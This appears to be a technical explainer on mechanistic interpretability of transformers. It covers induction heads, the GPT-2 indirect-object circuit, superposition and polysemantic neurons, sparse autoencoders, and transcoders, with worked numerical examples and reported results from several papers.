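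A last variant treated the heads that attend to copies as if they always attended to the current token. It recovered 86 per cent, and Redwood's researchers preferred it because its hypothesis was more specific. These percentages are not true fractions, since a bad hypothesis can score below zero. When asked to guess the score of the simple account, some of the researchers behind the original induction-head work came close to 35 per cent. So they already regarded the three steps as a simplification of what even a toy model does.

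### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict later text better. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

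Olsson and colleagues also changed the definition of an induction head, because weights are much harder to analyse in models with MLP layers. They counted any head that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. A head can pass this test without using the three steps above. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of a previous occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Finding induction heads in a large model therefore shows that it has the same behaviour as the toy models, but not necessarily the same circuit.

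They studied 34 models and gave six arguments, grading how well each one supports the claim that induction heads do most of the work:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
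| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models show similar trends | – | – | Analogy |

The first argument is based on a sudden change early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models gained less than 0.15 nats from the extra context before the change and about 0.4 nats after it, which makes the correct token roughly 1.5 times as probable on geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer. The models also started to make mistakes expected from induction heads, such as becoming worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" of the Harry Potter passage, because "Dursley"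 had followed "Mrs" both times before.

For the second argument, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one. This replaces the previous-token head, which would otherwise need an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. For the third argument, they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, which eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run this ablation on their full-scale models.

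For large models, then, the evidence is mostly correlational, and there is an obvious alternative explanation. The sudden change might be the point at which a model learns to compose heads in general, so other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning would appear along with induction heads. The best evidence that such heads do more than literal copying came from a few heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One attended to the corresponding word across English, French and German sentences. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. Both passed the random-token test, but a few examples can't show how much of in-context learning such heads provide.

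### Copying heads and task heads

Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Researchers have found heads whose outputs encode the task. The average output of these heads over many prompts for one task is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

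Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction on repeated random tokens. To get a head's function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average from prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads on the two scores did not overlap; in the others, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were related, as function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

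This relation can confound an ablation, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed up to 20 per cent of heads, ranked by one score, but kept any that were in the top 2 per cent by the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

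The result reversed on the loss measure from 2022. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from measuring different things.

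Induction heads could still be a necessary stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one.

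In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the incentive to copy. They trained models with a billion parameters and ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 per cent of the total. Accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than in an ordinary model. Only one of 128 heads ever passed a score of 80 per cent for attending to the right token, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps.

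On 34 tasks that call for new answers, the altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary one 20.6. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1, so part of the ordinary model's original score had come from copying. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time, and function-vector heads still developed in the altered one. This is good evidence against the idea that many induction heads have to form suddenly before a model can learn such tasks. It doesn't rule out a role for weaker induction heads, since the altered model still showed some matching behaviour. The main comparison used one training run per condition, and accuracy on many of the tasks was low.

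Definitions of induction also differ. The 2022 hypothesis included heads that match similar items as well as identical ones, while Yin and Steinhardt's score measures only attention on literal repeats. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA whatever the items are, and whose outputs behave like function vectors. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this link in Google's Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector for the ABA rule raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. Accuracy with the vector still reached 65 per cent when the symbolic induction heads were removed, so the vector largely replaced what they supply. The newer results are strong evidence against literal copying as the basis of few-shot learning,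 but weaker evidence against a broader idea of induction.

Literal copying in large models seems to depend on induction heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models without their token-level induction heads paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A separate set of heads, which copies whole words or concepts, still worked. But a short list of heads can miss much of the mechanism. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five identified induction heads accounted for only 60.8 per cent of a model's gain from repetition. Removing a larger group that included them eliminated nearly all of the gain, although removing the other heads one at a time had almost no effect.

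### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads are one component, but in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour. They studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with MLPs that had not been simplified for the purpose. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. Adhikari later reduced this task to bare sequences of names.

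To trace the circuit back from the output, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent along a chosen path with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. A large drop in the preference for "Mary" shows that the path matters. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes, which work roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before.
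2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and change the queries of the name-mover heads, steering them away from "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

The two-layer toy model relied on K-composition, while the indirect object identification circuit uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads feed induction heads through K-composition, induction heads feed S-inhibition heads through V-composition, and S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend through Q-composition.

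The induction heads also have a role here that neither the toy model nor the random-token test would have suggested. At the second "John" they attend to "went", the word after the first "John", but the circuit uses their output mainly to locate the first "John" rather than to predict "went". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the preference for "Mary" fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

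Wang and colleagues then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the original preference. But a smaller circuit that omitted two of the seven classes did about as well, so this test can't show that a circuit is complete. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the two. They agreed for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original preference.

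Redundancy is part of the difficulty. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Kamath and colleagues later suspected similar compensation in their own experiments. The researchers did use the circuit to work out a way to make the model fail. If "Mary" also appears twice, the signal for a repeated name no longer singles out "John". On such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

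All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads, and the experiments left the MLP layers intact. In early tests, removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out what those layers contribute.

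## Why MLP layers were hard to interpret

MLP layers hold two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters, and many attention heads exchange information with them. So circuits made only of attention heads, like the one in GPT-2 small, can account for less than a third of the parameters, as Elhage and colleagues conceded in 2021.

The team struggled to form hypotheses about MLP neurons, except for a group about 5 per cent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

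### Where path expansion stops

Path expansion still works for part of a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer. A neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights w, one row of the layer's first matrix. If we expand the stream as before and leave out biases and normalization, the neuron's input at position i is

p_i = w W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (w W^h_OV W_E) t_j

This is the earlier formula for the logits with w in place of W_U. The first term gives the effect of the current token on the neuron's input, and the second gives the effect of each token that a head attends to. The neuron's effect on the logits is just as simple, because its activation multiplies a fixed output vector o, so each unit of activation changes the logits by W_U o.

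The nonlinear function comes between the two and gives the neuron's activation, GeLU(p_i). GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Path expansion relies on f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), which neither function satisfies.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1, and that the current token and one attended token each add 1 to its input. The neuron outputs 0 if only one of them is present and 1 if both are. Each token's effect depends on the other, so we can't list a separate contribution for each token in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of all pairs would need 2.5 billion entries for this one neuron, and a table of all triples would need 125 trillion.

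The alternative is to study the neurons themselves as intermediate steps, working out what each one represents, what activates it and what it affects, as researchers had done with image-recognition networks. There was some reason to expect this to work. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the space of neurons would change the model's behaviour, unlike rotating the residual stream. This makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. There are also four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, which should leave more room for each feature to have its own neuron.

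### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron is active learns little about what the model has detected.

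The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. Features represented this way interfere with each other, because activating one also looks like slightly activating others.

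Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Place them as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. To store the features, the network adds up the arrows of the active ones, which gives a point h. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's arrow and applies ReLU. If every active feature has the value 1, the results are:

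| Active features | Values before ReLU | Values after ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes all the interference. When two are active, each is recovered at half its value, and when all three are active, none is recovered. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together.

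An alternative to the triangle is to give the first two features a dimension each and always guess the average value of the third. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³ for the triangle and p(1 − p) for the alternative. The triangle has a lower error when p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is about a twelfth as large.

The example also shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. Suppose the two coordinates of h are neurons. The first has the value 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is. Someone looking at one neuron at a time would see a confusing mix of features, even though the three features have a simple geometric arrangement.

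Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They generated synthetic features that were usually zero, and trained small networks to compress a list x of these features into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. In one experiment, 20 features of decreasing importance had to fit into five dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there were dimensions never helped.

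With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network arranged the features in pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In a triangle, three features share two dimensions, so each uses two thirds of a dimension. In another experiment, networks computed the absolute values of features in superposition. This is closer to what an MLP layer does, because an MLP layer has to compute with features as well as store them.

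These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, even though nothing in the network's design requires it. They don't show how much superposition a language model has. The researchers chose the features and their sparsity, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Elhage and colleagues suspected the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy networks. Bricken's team later argued that real features are often correlated and have similar effects on the output, which would make superposition in real models denser and more structured than in the toy networks.

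### An attempt to make neurons readable

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one could try to train networks that have less of it. Much the same team had tried this a few months earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GeLU with a function called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and the multiplication is done entry by entry. Large inputs suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

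On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalization step after SoLU restored the performance. To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, members of the team looked at passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. In a 64-layer model, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent.

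SoLU helped most in the early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. They found three neurons there that respond to the word "die" in languages other than English, one for German, one for Dutch and one for Afrikaans.

But the normalization step that restored performance probably also allowed superposition to return. It rescales the layer's activations, so it can enlarge a feature spread across neurons that SoLU has shrunk. One of the researchers checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, many more of its weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large. SoLU therefore seems to have made some features easier to read while hiding others. The recovery in performance is circumstantial evidence that models benefit from superposition.

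The team later lost confidence in the test because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active. The examples that activate it most are therefore a poor guide to whether it has a single meaning.

Bricken and colleagues report a more basic problem with changing the architecture: superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons, so removing it doesn't make neurons readable. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty, but in the other three it must split its probability evenly among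 three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts, because the loss is lower.

### Sparse autoencoders

The other option is to leave the network unchanged and look for its features after training. In the triangle example, if the features are rarely active together, most of the points h lie along three lines. A method that represents each point using as few directions as possible could recover the three arrows.

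A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does something like this for real activations. It is a small network that researchers train to reproduce an activation vector x after passing it through a wide layer of features, most of which are zero on any given input. In the version that Bricken's team used, the activation of feature i is

f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

and the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

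The vectors d_i are the feature directions, and together they form a dictionary. The researchers choose its size, which is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes feature activity as a proxy for the number of active features, which ordinary training methods can't minimize directly. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

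Bricken's team applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in most detail. It included features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. A human annotator scored a sample of features and neurons on how well an interpretation fitted their activity and their effect on the output. The median score was 12 for features, which meant a confident and specific interpretation, and 0 for neurons, which meant the annotator could not suggest one.

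When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model generated the kind of text that the feature seemed to represent, which supported these interpretations. They also trained an autoencoder on a version of the transformer with shuffled weights. It produced few interpretable features other than those for single tokens, so the richer features did not come from the statistics of the text alone.

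To see how much of the layer the features captured, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's loss rose by 21 per cent of the increase caused by setting the activations to zero, so the 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the layer's benefit. A run with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent. These figures don't measure how much of the layer anyone understands. Some features were hard to interpret, and a feature's weak activations often didn't fit its interpretation.

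In 2024, researchers extended the method to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Later assessments have been less favourable. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. As a result, they gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods.

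*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. On real models, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Good reconstruction and plausible labels are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

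### Why features alone do not give circuits

Even a perfect SAE dictionary would describe activations at only one point in the model. A description of a circuit must also include how each layer turns one set of features into the next. The one-layer transformer of 2023 avoided much of this problem because the only nonlinear step after its single MLP layer is the final normalization. Researchers could therefore multiply a feature's direction by fixed matrices to get its effect on the logits. In a deeper model, the path from one feature to another may pass through an MLP layer, which is nonlinear.

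Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this is hard. An SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Suppose a feature before an MLP layer has direction d and activation z, and a feature after the layer reads the layer's output along direction e. If normalization is fixed, a small increase in z changes the later feature's input at the rate

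Σ_n (e · o_n) σ′(p_n) (w_n · d)

The sum is over neurons. Neuron n has input weights w_n, output weights o_n and current input p_n, and σ′(p_n) is the slope of its nonlinear function at p_n. The two dot products are fixed, but the slope depends on everything else in the stream at that position.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to show the consequence. Suppose that switching on an earlier feature adds 1 to both neurons' inputs, and that a later feature adds the first neuron's activation and subtracts the second's. The rest of the text determines the inputs that the neurons already have:

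| Existing input to first neuron | Existing input to second neuron | Effect on the later feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +1 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same feature excites the later one in the first context, inhibits it in the second and has no effect in the third, so no single number can describe the connection. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so the effect can vary in far more ways.

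Researchers can still measure how much an earlier feature affects a later one on a particular prompt, by intervening on the earlier feature or computing the slopes. In an example from Dunefsky's team, an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. Researchers can't tell from that prompt whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without this effect. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer, but hides how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

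*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. It studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance as well, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form, making neuron circuits about as small as those built from SAE features.

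Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that link cities to their states, and could change the model's answer by steering them. Their circuits use the model's own parts, so they avoid the reconstruction errors of an SAE. But a small circuit can still contain neurons that mean something else in other texts. The method also freezes part of each neuron's nonlinear function at its value on the prompt, so the connection strengths it computes still depend on that prompt.

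Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connection strengths that would hold for every input, so they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider and sparser network trained to imitate the layer.

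## Transcoders as a traceable substitute for MLP layers

A transcoder has the same basic structure as an MLP layer, but it is much wider and only a few of its units are active at once. It takes in the vector x that enters the MLP layer and computes an activation for each feature:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its output is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature:

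TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector e_i, which determines when feature i is active. Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector d_i, the direction that feature i writes to the residual stream. To train a transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues minimize

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(x)

A transcoder is trained to compute an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Because it imitates what the layer does, researchers can replace the layer with it. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same equations and the same kind of loss, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input, so it describes the model's activations at one point.

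Training a transcoder to imitate an MLP layer does not seem to make its features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features, 6 of which seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, and 38 of the SAE features, 16 of which seemed to do so. The sample is too small to show a clear difference, but Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained transcoders and SAEs on the same model and data, and found the transcoder features significantly more interpretable (*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, 2025).

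### A fixed weight times an activation

Take feature i in one layer and feature j in a later one. Feature i adds z_i d_i to the stream, and feature j reads the stream by taking its dot product with e_j. At the same token, the direct contribution of feature i to the input of feature j is therefore

z_i (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i depends on the prompt. The weight d_i · e_j does not, so researchers can compute it once from the trained transcoders. (The normalization step before the later layer rescales all contributions at a position by the same factor.)

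This helps with the surname example, where one prompt could not show whether English surnames would activate a later feature as Polish ones did. Suppose the later feature has a bias of −1, weights of 0.5 from the Polish feature and 0.4 from the English one, and no other inputs. A Polish activation of 4 contributes 2, which gives the later feature an activation of 1. An English activation of 4 contributes 1.6, which is also enough to activate it. A Polish activation of 1 contributes only 0.5, so the later feature stays off. We can therefore use the weights to see that English surnames could activate the later feature without running another prompt, although whether it is active in a given case still depends on the total of its inputs.

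Two neurons in different layers also have a fixed weight between them, but transcoder features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. A transcoder feature also has only one nonlinear function to account for, unlike an SAE feature.

An attention head adds a second factor that depends on the prompt. If feature i is active at token s and a head carries its output to token t, the contribution to feature j is

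z_i A_ts (e_j · W_OV d_i)

Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weight A_ts as given and don't explain how the head computed it.

The same approach links features to the vocabulary. The vector W_Eᵀ e_i, which Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding, lists how strongly each token's embedding directly excites feature i. It is analogous to the direct term in the path expansion of a neuron's input. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest entries included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

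To test how much these connections reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen features respond to without reading any text that activated them. One feature received input from features for semicolons at the current token, years such as 1971 at the previous token, surnames before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations. When they checked, the passages that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

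The weight between two transcoder features is the same for every input, but it may not matter for any of them. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with millions of features, which all communicate through the same residual stream, and found large weights between features that are never active together, which they call interference. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant share linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. When they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together, more of a feature's top connections made sense. However, the adjusted weights depend on a sample of text as well as on the original weights.

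### How GPT-2 small compares years

The main case study of Dunefsky and colleagues uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 37. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already shown that the second-to-last MLP layer of GPT-2 small is important for this task, and had examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that layer with a transcoder and ran all 100 prompts of this form, one for each start year from 1700 to 1799.

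They ranked the transcoder's features by how much their activation varied across the prompts. The top features received their strongest input from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, through one attention head in the preceding layer. The weights alone showed the same pattern, which was somewhat unexpected because only 100 of the vocabulary's 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The most variable features respond to start years within a certain range, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

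They then kept only the top k features, set the others to zero, and measured how strongly the model preferred correct years. They repeated this with the top k neurons of the original layer. The features did better than the neurons when k was below 24, and just a few features recovered most of the model's original performance. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the logits of all the years about equally.

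Removing that feature improved the result, but Dunefsky and colleagues had chosen it because it lowered the score, so the improvement is not independent evidence for the transcoder. The transcoder also never matched the original layer's performance, so its features are a simple description of most, but not all, of the computation.

### Features that write to every later layer

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer. If several layers do similar work, each of these per-layer transcoders needs its own version of the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues avoid much of this duplication with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

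a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Each feature therefore has one encoder vector, but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together by minimizing the sum of two terms:

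L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

Here y^ℓ is the real MLP output, λ and c are hyperparameters, and ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the norm of feature i's concatenated decoder vectors. Without this norm, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. It is 0.46 at 0.5, 0.96 at 2 and almost exactly 1 at 4. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features, and a very strong activation adds little more to the penalty than a moderate one.

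It also favours features that several layers share. Suppose four layers need the same information. If each had a separate feature with a value of 1 inside the tanh, the total penalty would be 4 tanh(1), or about 3.05. A single feature that writes the same four decoder vectors would have a value of 2 inside the tanh, because its joined decoder vector is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 times as long. Its penalty would be tanh(2), or about 0.96.

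Layers repeat each other's work partly because the residual stream grows with depth in many models. Normalization divides by the size of the stream, so information from early layers fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them all into features in layer 1.

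They compared the two designs, each with 10 million features, using graphs of a capital-city analogy. The average path length from the prompt to the answer, weighted by influence, was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path has fewer steps to interpret, and a missing feature is less likely to break it. But the original model may go through the steps that the CLT merges, and Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that the sparsity penalty can reward a CLT for skipping real intermediate steps.

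Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of compute to train. In a model with L layers, a first-layer feature has L decoder vectors and a last-layer feature has one, so a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million features for the 9B version, trained on three times as much text, would take about 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders trained with the same amount of compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance.

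A group from five organisations, including some of the same Anthropic researchers, later made a similar comparison in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025). They report that CLTs for GPT-2 generally did better than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically.

Changing the type of transcoder can also change the explanation. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* studied the year-comparison task in GPT-2 with a CLT. According to a summary by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, some features were active only when the start year ended in a number close to 11, and others promoted large numbers regardless of the start year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably come from the way training rewards sparsity.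 It is therefore unclear how much of this division into features comes from GPT-2 and how much from the substitute.

### How closely the substitute matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To build a replacement model, they swap the output of every MLP layer for the CLT's reconstruction and let the attention layers run as usual. This is harder than reconstructing each layer from the original model's activations, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Later features then receive vectors unlike those in their training data, and the errors can compound.

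With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, after excluding its books. They kept a passage only if the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. *Cross-Layer TopK*, by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a selection procedure based on the same work. They also excluded common tokens and any token already in the prompt, which rules out simple copying.

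This selection makes it hard to say how often the two models would agree on ordinary text. Near-certain predictions are easy for an inexact substitute to match, so leaving them out probably lowers the score. Leaving out the original model's mistakes could raise it, since many of those predictions may have such narrow margins that a small error would change them.

The errors in individual layers are easier to compare across the two models. For each model's largest CLT, the table gives the normalized reconstruction error, averaged over layers, and the number of active features per token, counted across all layers.

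| Original model | Features in the CLT | Active per token | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

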